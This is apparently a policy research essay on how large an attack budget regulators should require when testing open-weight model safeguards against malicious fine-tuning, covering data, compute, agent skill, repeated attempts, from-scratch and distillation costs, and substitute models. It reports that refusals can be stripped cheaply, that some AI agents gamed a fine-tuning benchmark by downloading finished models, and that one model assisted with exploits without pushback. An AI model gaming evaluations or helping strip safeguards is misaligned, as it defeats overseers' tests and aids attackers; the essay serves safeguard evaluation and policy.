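An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs very little data. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples from a public collection of harmful requests and answers for their main attacks. On two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, 64 examples were enough to reach 0.86 and 0.93 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. More data made the attack somewhat stronger, raising the best scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 0.63 with 64 examples to about 0.7 with 3,000.

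Restoring missing knowledge takes far more data. Three hundred million tokens is roughly 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much needing this data would hinder an attacker.

There are good reasons to doubt that data filtering would hold back a determined attacker for long. The dangerous texts that developers filter out came largely from the public web, so an attacker can usually collect them again. Many are also dual-use, such as a paper on how a virus evades immunity, which may help a vaccine researcher as much as a weapon-maker, and journals are unlikely to withdraw a whole field's literature. The attacker must sort the relevant texts from everything else, but a developer's filter already does this on a much larger collection.

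Some data is scarce, such as unpublished protocols, records of failed experiments, and the practical tricks laboratory workers teach one another. This scarcity does little to strengthen data filtering as a safeguard, because an unfiltered model would mostly not have seen that material either. It matters more when an attacker wants to teach a model more than ordinary training would have, as someone aiming at a higher capability tier might.

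An attacker can also use another model to write the training examples. This works only if that model has the relevant knowledge and will output it, and someone still has to check the examples for mistakes. If such a model exists, the attacker may be better off using it directly.

Documents can even make fine-tuning unnecessary. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. They knew of no direct test of whether, on complicated real tasks, a large model without such knowledge can use documents as well as one that has it, and human experts search better than novices. Still, the data budget should specify which documents a tester may give the model during use, as well as how many tokens of training data the tester may gather, from what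 kinds of source, and with how much expert checking.

### How much skill AI agents now supply

Fine-tuning used to require a person who could write a training program, choose its settings and work out why a run had failed. AI coding agents now do much of this. In ten-hour trials, Rank and colleagues asked each agent to improve a model's score on a test. They gave it internet access and one H100, but no starter code, training data or settings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a dataset, wrote the training program, recovered from the timeout mentioned above and fixed an error caused by a missing file. It raised the model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3% in nine hours and 20 minutes. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and the GPU would have cost about $28 at $3 an hour.

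Across seven tests, the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% on the same benchmark for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for a group of cooperating agents built on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32.0% in an ordinary coding tool. That result may be the most relevant to malicious fine-tuning, because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model and its developer can't stop an attacker from using it.

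Agents are also learning to produce training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes ANDES, an add-on that lets an agent generate data, diagnose what the trained model still gets wrong, and generate more. According to *TrainExplorer*, GLM-4.7 scored 33.4% with ANDES. In the March tests, the same model had scored 7.5% in a general-purpose coding tool, no better than doing nothing. The set-ups differed, so data generation may not explain all of the difference.

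The averages understate what agents can do with a narrow goal. On a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly, one agent raised the score of Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%. Removing refusals is also a narrow goal, and a program can easily check whether a model has answered. An attacker probably needs little more skill than it takes to rent a GPU and find an agent that will help. Hossain and colleagues' toolkit also automates the search for good settings, which a user can start with one command.

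Teaching a model dangerous biology is harder to delegate to agents. The benchmark measures progress on harmless tasks with a ready-made scoring system. An attacker working on a novel pathogen has no such system, so still needs an expert to judge the results. The benchmark's models also have at most 4 billion parameters, and the agents had a single GPU, so their scores are weak evidence that they could fine-tune a trillion-parameter model.

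Some agents cheated by downloading a finished model instead of training the one they had. An attacker would sensibly do the same if somebody had already posted an unlocked copy.

The skill part of a budget should state what kinds of experts the attacker can call on and for how many hours. It should also assume that the attacker has the best AI agent that will cooperate, since a tester who imitates a novice working without AI represents very few real attackers.

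### What repeated attempts cost

The budget for one run understates what an attack requires if the attacker has to try several settings to find one that works. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, and 30 for their two largest models. Search software chose the learning rate, number of steps and other settings for each trial based on earlier results. The researchers then kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability.

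The longest of their trials ran for 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per batch and at most 2,048 tokens per example, for a total of at most 34 million tokens. By the formula, a trial of that size on an 8-billion-parameter model would take just over an hour of H100 time, or about $3.40 at $3 an hour. Forty such trials would cost at most $136, plus the cost of scoring the results. Forty attempts at the 300-million-token run would cost about $1,050 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and $4,800 on the one with 32 billion active parameters, before the costs the formula omits.

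A careful attacker would spend less by testing settings in short runs. Forty runs at a tenth of the full length, plus one full run with the best settings, cost as much as five full runs, or about $130 on the smaller model. Short runs may favour settings that look good early and then stall, so some attackers would need a second round.

The number of attempts matters so much because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

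$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but 40 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A tester who tried only once would usually miss the weakness. Real attempts aren't independent, and search software that learns from failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Results from AI agents also vary widely from run to run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on the function-calling test over three sets of runs, with a standard deviation of 50.8 percentage points. An attacker can run the agent several times and keep the best model, so the average matters less to an attacker than to someone comparing agents.

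An attacker who makes several attempts has to work out which one produced the best model. A program can score refusals for almost nothing, so extra attempts cost little more than GPU time. But if a biologist has to spend two days reading each model's answers, 40 attempts take 80 days of the biologist's working time, which costs far more than the computing.

### One dollar figure or separate limits

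A rule-maker can combine everything into one price:

$$c = d + w + n\,(pH + e)$$

Here $d$ is the cost of data, $w$ is the cost of skilled work to prepare the attack, $n$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the hourly price of a GPU, $H$ is the GPU-hours per attempt, and $e$ is the cost of judging each result. A single figure allows for attackers spending less on experts and more on computing if that works better. It is also easy to compare with the cost of getting a dangerous model another way.

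A dollar budget is easier to game, however. At the prices IntuitionLabs lists, $1,000 buys between 81 and 725 hours on an H100. A developer that wants to pass can test on the most expensive cloud and charge its engineers' salaries to the budget. The amount of work a dollar buys also changes without anyone revising the rule. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 in August, so a fixed sum bought about a third less computing. The size of the rise is uncertain, since two articles that cite the same data, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), put the increase since January at 35% and 54%.

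Separate limits on compute, data, expert hours and attempts are easier to test than a single budget in money. An inspector can count operations, tokens and runs from the training logs without arguing about prices. Expert hours are harder to verify, but a timesheet is better evidence than a claim that the testers were skilled.

Developers may build a defence for exactly those limits. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this risk by weakening one of their attacks to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful, and tuning the settings of two defences against it. One of the defences, Booster, is a training method meant to blunt harmful fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tuned version cut the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82, so a nearly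 useless safeguard would have passed a rule that specified the weak attack.

Separate limits can also miss attackers who use more of one resource and less of another. A rule that allows 10 million tokens and 40 attempts doesn't cover someone who gathers 100 million tokens and tries four times, even though that attack might take no more resources overall.

It is probably most practical to set the budget in dollars and have the regulator convert it into a minimum amount of testing at published reference prices. For example, a hypothetical $50,000 budget could cover 5,000 H100-hours at $3 each, $10,000 of data, 200 hours of specialists' time at $100 an hour, and $5,000 for judging the results of at least 40 attempts. The tester should be free to move money between these categories and to choose the learning rate, batch size and mix of data, so that the developer has no fixed recipe to defend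 against.

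## Pegging the budget to the cost of training an equivalent model

Once a budget is in dollars, a regulator can compare it with what an attacker would pay to get the same capability another way, such as by training a model from scratch. Researchers who design tamper-resistant models have long treated that training cost as the limit of what a safeguard can achieve, so a regulator could set the requirement as a share of it.

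### Why from-scratch cost is a ceiling

Let $S_k$ be the least an attacker must spend to train, from random weights, a model that reaches tier $k$. An attacker who has only this route and the safeguarded model to choose from will pay

$$\min\{\,C_k(\theta),\ S_k\,\}$$

Suppose $S_k$ is $10 million. Raising the circumvention cost from $2 million to $8 million makes the attacker pay $6 million more. Raising it from $8 million to $50 million makes the attacker pay only $2 million more, because the attacker can train a new model for $10 million instead. Raising the circumvention cost beyond $S_k$ therefore adds no further protection.

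An attacker who can afford to train an equivalent model still gains by breaking the safeguard if that costs less than training, though people often claim otherwise. If training costs $10 million and breaking the safeguard costs $2 million, the attacker saves $8 million and probably several months. The cost of training therefore sets an upper limit on a useful budget but doesn't justify any particular figure below it.

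Pegging the budget this way also assumes that training a model and fine-tuning one differ only in cost. Training a large model takes a bigger cluster and a more experienced team than fine-tuning one, and somebody is more likely to notice. An attacker with $10 million may still be unable to train a working model.

### From self-destructing models to TAR

The idea goes back at least to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022). *Self-Destructing Models* aimed to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". It defined two measures of success, both comparing the protected model with a randomly initialised one. The first is how well each learns the harmful task from the same small dataset, and the second is how much compute each needs to reach the same performance.

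Their experiment measured only the first. They took BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and tried to keep it useful for identifying people's professions from their biographies while blocking it from identifying their gender. Their method repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so the attacker does badly. Even after a search over 50 settings, fine-tuning the blocked model worked about as well as training one with random weights.

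The baseline was a randomly initialized model trained only on the harmful task, which costs far less than repeating the original training. On the unedited biographies, this model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the researchers had to replace the pronouns to make the task hard enough to study. Training a model from scratch to have a particular capability can cost almost nothing, however much the developer spent on the original model.

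In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same aim to image models and called training from scratch the attacker's "worst-case scenario". They pre-trained a classifier on one set of images and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Fine-tuning gave about 85% accuracy on the unprotected model but between 10% and 15% on the protected one, hardly better than guessing. A new model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone reached 62.7%.

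Those numbers illustrate the ceiling. An attacker can abandon the protected classifier and still get 62.7%, so the defence reduces what the attacker can achieve from 85% to about 63%. Pushing the protected model down to 15% adds no further protection.

Such defences also seem unlikely to hold. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods of this general kind, mostly on image models. They changed one part of the attack at a time, such as the harmful data or the fine-tuning method, and in many cases the protected model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

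Research on language models turned the aim into an assumption about attackers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, assumes that an attacker will not spend "a significant fraction" of the pre-training compute, because with that much compute the attacker could train a model without safeguards. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and it usually accounts for most of the training cost.

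The reason they give supports a limit at 100% of the cost of pre-training, not 10%, since an attacker who spends 10% to break a safeguard still saves the other 90%. The assumption is reasonable as a description of the attackers a paper tries to stop, but a regulator who copied it into a rule would exempt developers from defending against attacks that make economic sense.

### What 1%, 10% and 100% would mean

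Two open-weight models illustrate how large the required budgets could be. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B but gave no price, so the table uses DeepSeek's rate for both.

| Model | 100% of training cost | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | $560,000 | $56,000 |
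| Llama 3.1 405B | $62 million | $6.2 million | $620,000 |

Even the 1% column is demanding. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 1% of its training compute would cover fine-tuning on about 148 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as in the Deep Ignorance test. That compute would also cost more than ten times as much as the $4,400 of work that weakened GLM-5.3's refusals.

Some recent experiments show how far safeguards are from 1%. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained small language models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker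 needed to bring each model's predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model.

The attack on their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The twentyfold improvement is impressive, but the model was pre-trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20.6 billion in total, so the attack used only about 0.01% as many tokens as pre-training. A 1% rule would require a safeguard that withstands about a hundred times as many tokens. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, the attack would take about 30 seconds on one H100 and cost about three cents.

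Deep Ignorance did better by this measure. Its models were trained on about 550 billion tokens and resisted fine-tuning on 300 million, or roughly 0.05% as many. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one project measured how well the model predicted text and the other used question-answering tests.

A fixed percentage may also get harder to meet as models grow. Between the smallest and largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, the number of tokens needed to undo their method rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million, but pre-training grew faster, so the share fell from 0.017% to 0.010%. With filtering alone, the share fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. The largest model is still tiny by commercial standards, and the researchers used a gentler setting for it, so this is weak evidence about a trillion-parameter model. Still, a safeguard that meets 1% on a small model may not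 meet it on a large one.

The 100% column may be out of reach for defences that work by slowing down later training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed one that rescales parts of the weights so that fine-tuning can proceed only in tiny steps, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about a broad class of such defences, including theirs, can restore fast training with only a linear increase in the model's size.

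There is therefore no good way to derive 1% or 10%. The from-scratch argument supports a limit of 100%, and experiments suggest that developers can currently achieve a small fraction of 1%. Any percentage in between has to come from a judgement about attackers, which would be clearer in dollars.

### An attacker needs only the dangerous part

A general model learns poetry, cooking and tax law along with virology, and an attacker planning a biological weapon has no use for most of it. If the attacker could train a model on the relevant material alone, $S_k$ might be a small fraction of what the developer paid. A safeguard that withstood fine-tuning worth 10% of the developer's training cost could then be stronger than is useful.

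The best reply is that a model's dangerous abilities depend on its general ones. To help somebody through a difficult laboratory procedure, a model has to understand questions, follow instructions and reason about what went wrong, and it learns to do this from general text. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) offers some support. It tested whether training random weights on only the data for a chosen set of abilities would produce a model with just those abilities. The resulting model could not produce basic language and scored nearly 0%.

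That experiment did not involve a hazardous subject, and an attacker could add enough ordinary text to teach the model to write. The reply is also weaker for models whose output isn't conversation, because someone who wants a classifier, like the gender classifier in Henderson's experiment, may need very little general ability. For conversational help with weapons, $S_k$ is probably below the cost of copying the whole model but well above the cost of training on the dangerous texts alone.

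A regulator could narrow this down by measuring how much general training it takes to reach the tier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made a similar measurement for medical knowledge. They trained models of increasing size on unfiltered data and plotted how well each predicted medical text against its training compute. They then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did the same for biology with four small models trained on Wikipedia, fitting separate curves for biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge.

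To apply this to a capability tier, the regulator would replace text prediction with the dangerous-capability measure $D$ and find the point at which the curve crosses $\tau_k$. Suppose a developer spent $60 million on a model, but unfiltered models of the same kind reach the tier after $6 million of training. The ceiling would then be at most $6 million, so a budget set at 100% of the developer's cost would be at least ten times higher than is useful.

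The numbers from these conversions are easy to misuse. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown for a 1.8-billion-parameter model when they removed individual medical words and phrases, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure describes how little the model knew at release, but a developer could wrongly present it as the compute needed to restore the knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered individual tokens from their 1.03-billion-parameter model, 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning closed the gap, about 0.001% of the model's pre-training.

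### The final run is only part of the bill

The ceiling could also be higher than the published figures. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers the final training of DeepSeek-V3 but not the earlier research and trial runs. It also assumes that the developer can rent GPUs by the hour, and it omits salaries. Employing twenty engineers for a year at $300,000 each would add $6 million, more than doubling the total. An attacker who made serious mistakes might have to pay for the final run twice.

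On the other hand, an attacker doesn't have to repeat the original developer's research. DeepSeek published a detailed account of its methods, and anyone who copies a known design can skip most of the experiments that led to it. The budget should therefore reflect what a competent follower would pay today, which depends on how much the developer and its rivals have published. If the training methods are secret, that could be several times the price of the final run, but if they are well documented, it is probably close to the price of the final run plus a modest allowance for staff and failures.

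A group can also split the cost. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes methods for training one model on computers in many places. In one case, training on a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. A terrorist cell can't recruit openly, so this matters more for hobbyists who want an unrestricted model and may have no harmful purpose. If they publish the model, everyone else gets it for free.

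A rule based on training cost would also need an independent way to calculate that cost, because a percentage rule gives developers a reason to understate it by leaving out expenses. The regulator could estimate training compute as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, then multiply by a published GPU price and add a fixed percentage for staff and failed runs.

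### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from far fewer tokens than the teacher did, because the teacher's answers are more consistent and relevant than text from the web.

Researchers who design defences tend to leave this attack out of their threat models. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the protected one. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of protections for image generators, excludes attackers who train a replacement on the model's outputs, and explains that no defence in the weights can withstand this even in principle. The replacement starts from its own random weights, so it doesn't inherit whatever made the original's weights hard to fine-tune.

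To estimate roughly what this route might cost, suppose an attacker uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, to generate 100 billion tokens, then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about $7.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, because the teacher only runs forwards, and training the student takes about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$. The total is less than 0.4% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the speed assumed earlier and $2 an hour, it comes to about $17,000, but generating text usually uses a GPU less efficiently than training does, so the real cost could be several times higher.

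The student would almost certainly be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, but the main uncertainty is by how much. Chan and colleagues described a disagreement over this in 2023. Some researchers thought training on a larger model's answers was a cheap way to improve a small one drastically, while others found that the small model copied the style of the answers without becoming much more accurate. Both can be right, since a model can easily learn style from examples but not broad factual knowledge. This kind of training is therefore less useful to an attacker who needs a reliable guide to a complicated procedure.

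The student also learns only what the teacher can and will output, so the attacker still has to find the dangerous material and fine-tune the student on it. But this may be easier than fine-tuning the teacher directly. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge and distilled that model into a new one, which matched a model trained only on benign data. If a student distilled from a DETER model likewise behaves like an ordinary filtered model, fine-tuning it would take only about a twentieth as many tokens as fine-tuning the teacher.

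A closed model that does have the dangerous knowledge might be a better teacher, but its developer can cut off anyone who requests suspicious amounts of text. Distillation therefore seems more useful for removing tamper resistance than for acquiring dangerous knowledge. It makes sense to count distillation as one of the routes in $S_k$, so that the ceiling becomes the cost of the cheapest new model that reaches the tier, whether the attacker trains it on web text or on another model's answers.

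### Cheap models can be more dangerous than expensive ones

The most serious problem with a percentage, already seen in Anthropic's 1% clause, is that training cost doesn't track hazard. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that reads and writes DNA as a language model handles text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on the genomes of more than 128,000 species. In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. As a safeguard, Evo 2's developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

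Training Evo 2 cost about $10 million, by a rough estimate. The usual formula for training compute gives a figure of the same order. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion DNA letters takes about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would cost about $4.7 million at $3 per GPU-hour, excluding staff and failed runs.

Under a 1% rule, the safeguard on Evo 2 would have to withstand a $100,000 attack. The safeguard on Llama 3.1 405B, a general chatbot model from 2024 that newer open-weight models have overtaken, would have to withstand a $620,000 attack. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, but its budget would be about an eleventh as large, whatever the percentage.

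Defenders of the peg can answer that training cost is meant to measure how much a safeguard can accomplish, not how dangerous a model is, and that a safeguard can accomplish less when the model is cheap to train. If anyone with $10 million can train another Evo 2, neither a safeguard that costs $50 million to break nor a refusal to release the model will stop them.

This answer works for a limit of 100% but not for a small percentage. If safeguards only have to withstand $100,000 of fine-tuning, anyone with between $100,000 and $10 million gains a capability they could not otherwise have afforded. A safeguard on Evo 2 could stop these people, but under the 1% rule it would not have to.

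It follows that from-scratch cost is better as a cap on the budget than as its basis. If $A_k$ is the attack that the regulator wants safeguards at tier $k$ to withstand, based on who could do harm with that capability, the required budget would be

$$B_k = \min\{\,A_k,\ S_k\,\}$$

With $A_k$ at $1 million, both Evo 2 and a $60 million model in the same tier would have to withstand a $1 million attack, provided that training a new model to reach the tier costs at least that much. With $A_k$ at $20 million, Evo 2 would only have to withstand an attack of about $10 million. The developer would then have to show that training from scratch costs that little, and the regulator could check this claim against published training runs.

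A low cap is not enough to show that a model is safe to release. The cap is based on the assumption that attackers with $10 million could and would train their own model, but many may lack the skill or patience. The regulator could therefore leave a margin above $S_k$ if the harm is grave enough.

### If governments monitored large training runs

The ceiling would also rise if training a model from scratch carried a risk of getting caught, a possibility Domenic Rosati (posting as domenicrosati) raised in the online exchange described earlier. Under monitoring, the attacker has to hide the run or risk arrest, which raises $S_k$ above the bill for computing and staff and makes a stronger safeguard worth having. The fine-tuning needed to break a safeguard close to the ceiling would be about as large as a new training run, so both of the attacker's options would be visible.

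How much this helps depends on the amount of training compute at which monitoring starts. Training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for Llama 3.1 405B, so a reporting rule with SB 1047's threshold of $10^{26}$ would not cover a repeat of either, or of Evo 2. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold for most models but only $10^{23}$ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2.

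Monitoring adds much less protection to current safeguards. Even an attack using 1% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, which 64 GPUs could finish in 18 days, and it would look like a company adapting a model to its own business. Researchers have needed far less compute than that to break existing safeguards. A government that runs its own data centres could also train whatever it liked without reporting to anyone.

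## Pegging the budget to the cost of adapting another available model

Few attackers would train a model from scratch while capable ones are free to download. An attacker who finds one model's safeguard too expensive to break is more likely to switch to a model with a weaker safeguard. A regulator could therefore decide that no safeguard has to withstand an attack that costs more than switching models (the substitute cost).

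### Why the weakest available model matters most

Let $R_k$ be the substitute cost at tier $k$. It is the lowest circumvention cost among all the other models $r$ that the attacker can obtain:

$$R_k = \min_{r \neq \theta} C_k(r)$$

The attacker pays the lesser of $C_k(\theta)$ and $R_k$. If breaking a new model's safeguard costs $1 million but adapting a rival's model to give the same help costs $5,000, the attacker pays $5,000, and the other $995,000 of resistance adds no protection.

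In cyber, adapting another available model already costs very little at the level the best open-weight models have reached. Weakening GLM-5.3's refusals cost $4,400, and an attacker may not need to weaken a model's refusals at all. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped government testers with exploits and offensive operations without any pushback. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research summaries, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

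Removing a model's safeguards seems to be cheap in biology too. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models nearly as capable as the best closed ones and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", although she adds that information is only one small step towards an attack.

The formula omits the cost of running an unlocked model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts would therefore cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $1,200 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a new model that matched GLM-5.2's performance at V4-Pro's running cost would add risk even if the new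 model and GLM-5.2 were both free to unlock. For attacks that attackers can repeat many times, the regulator should add running costs to both sides of the comparison.

Anyone setting the budget this way also has to decide whether closed models count as available. An attacker can sometimes jailbreak a closed model, but the developer can close the attacker's account, so it is a poor substitute for an open-weight model in a project that takes months. It seems reasonable to count closed models only for help that an attacker could get in a few sessions.

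### The link to marginal risk

Substitute cost quantifies marginal risk, an older idea in the debate over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the risk of misuse that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They found that existing research was not good enough to measure it for most kinds of misuse.

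The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, used the same comparison in its 2024 report on open weights. The *Public Safety* chapter, which covers weapons and cyberattacks, compared the help that open models give with the help available from closed models, search engines and free hacking tools such as Metasploit. It concluded that the marginal risk was unclear in both fields. It also cited work that removed Llama 2-Chat 13B's safety training for less than $200.

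Suppose a new model costs $50,000 to make dangerous. If the cheapest substitute costs $1 million, the release gives dangerous help to everyone who can raise $50,000 but not $1 million. Richer attackers save money, but they could have used the substitute anyway. If the cheapest substitute costs $5,000, the release gives dangerous help to nobody who couldn't already get it, and a stronger safeguard would not have kept anyone out.

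Marginal risk is the broader idea, because it also takes into account textbooks, search engines and anything else that helps an attacker, but it is harder to turn into a test. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is easy to get elsewhere, but they say most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

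### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison that a developer has published. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber, then compared the result with other models.

The assumed attacker is skilled, has good training software, and can collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on GPU time. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a finished one. The seven-figure sum is the attacker's assumed budget, not the cost of the experiment.

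Most of the work used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. With only minor changes to the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general benchmarks held up.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data combined public and internal biology question sets with laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cyber, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. The researchers described the training only in outline to avoid instructing attackers, so an outsider could not repeat the attack exactly or work out its cost.

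They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models from other developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
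|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
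| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Cyber training barely helped. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and it failed them mostly because of general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

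Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability available in open models but did not advance it much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They admitted that they had not maliciously fine-tuned the other open models or given them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. Similar training would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which makes their conclusion about it more cautious.

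The study compared an attacked gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had attacked, so it doesn't provide $R_k$, the most important number for a substitute peg. Finding $R_k$ would require attacking the rivals too, to determine the smallest attack budget that brings one of them to the tier.

The study also measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become rather than how long its safeguards held. Wallace and colleagues did not look for the smallest attack that would strip the model's refusals, which other research suggests would be very small. The model stayed below High after the large attack because it lacked the capability, so it could pass the rule at that tier even if its refusals hardly slowed an attacker. The result may also understate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. The researchers list small training sets and simple tools among the study's limits, and say that restoring the documents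 OpenAI had filtered out of the training data might have helped the attacker.

No developer appears to have published a full repeat of this test. The closest is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned its 2026 models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models in weapons and cyber tests. The post doesn't describe any further training to increase the models' biological or cyber skill, and it gives conclusions rather than scores. Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release.

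### How soon a substitute appears

When a closed model is the first to reach a new tier, no open-weight substitute exists yet. How long one usually takes to appear therefore matters for this peg, and two organisations have measured it.

| Organisation and date | Capability | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
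| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI bases its general figure on an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, but in long attacks on a simulated network it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities.

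NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by about four months in cyber, while Epoch AI estimates six to seven months for the same model, so the estimate depends on the choice of tests. All the 2026 figures fall between four and seven months. If a closed model reaches a cyber tier in January, an open-weight model might reach it between May and August.

That is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also warns against applying the cyber lag to other fields. None of these estimates covers biology, where a regulator would most want one.

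The delay between one open-weight model and the next can be much shorter. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it that summer, and NIST ranked GLM-5.3 first after its release in August. The first developer to reach a tier with an open model may therefore have the only open model at that tier for just weeks.

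### One careless release lowers the requirement for everyone

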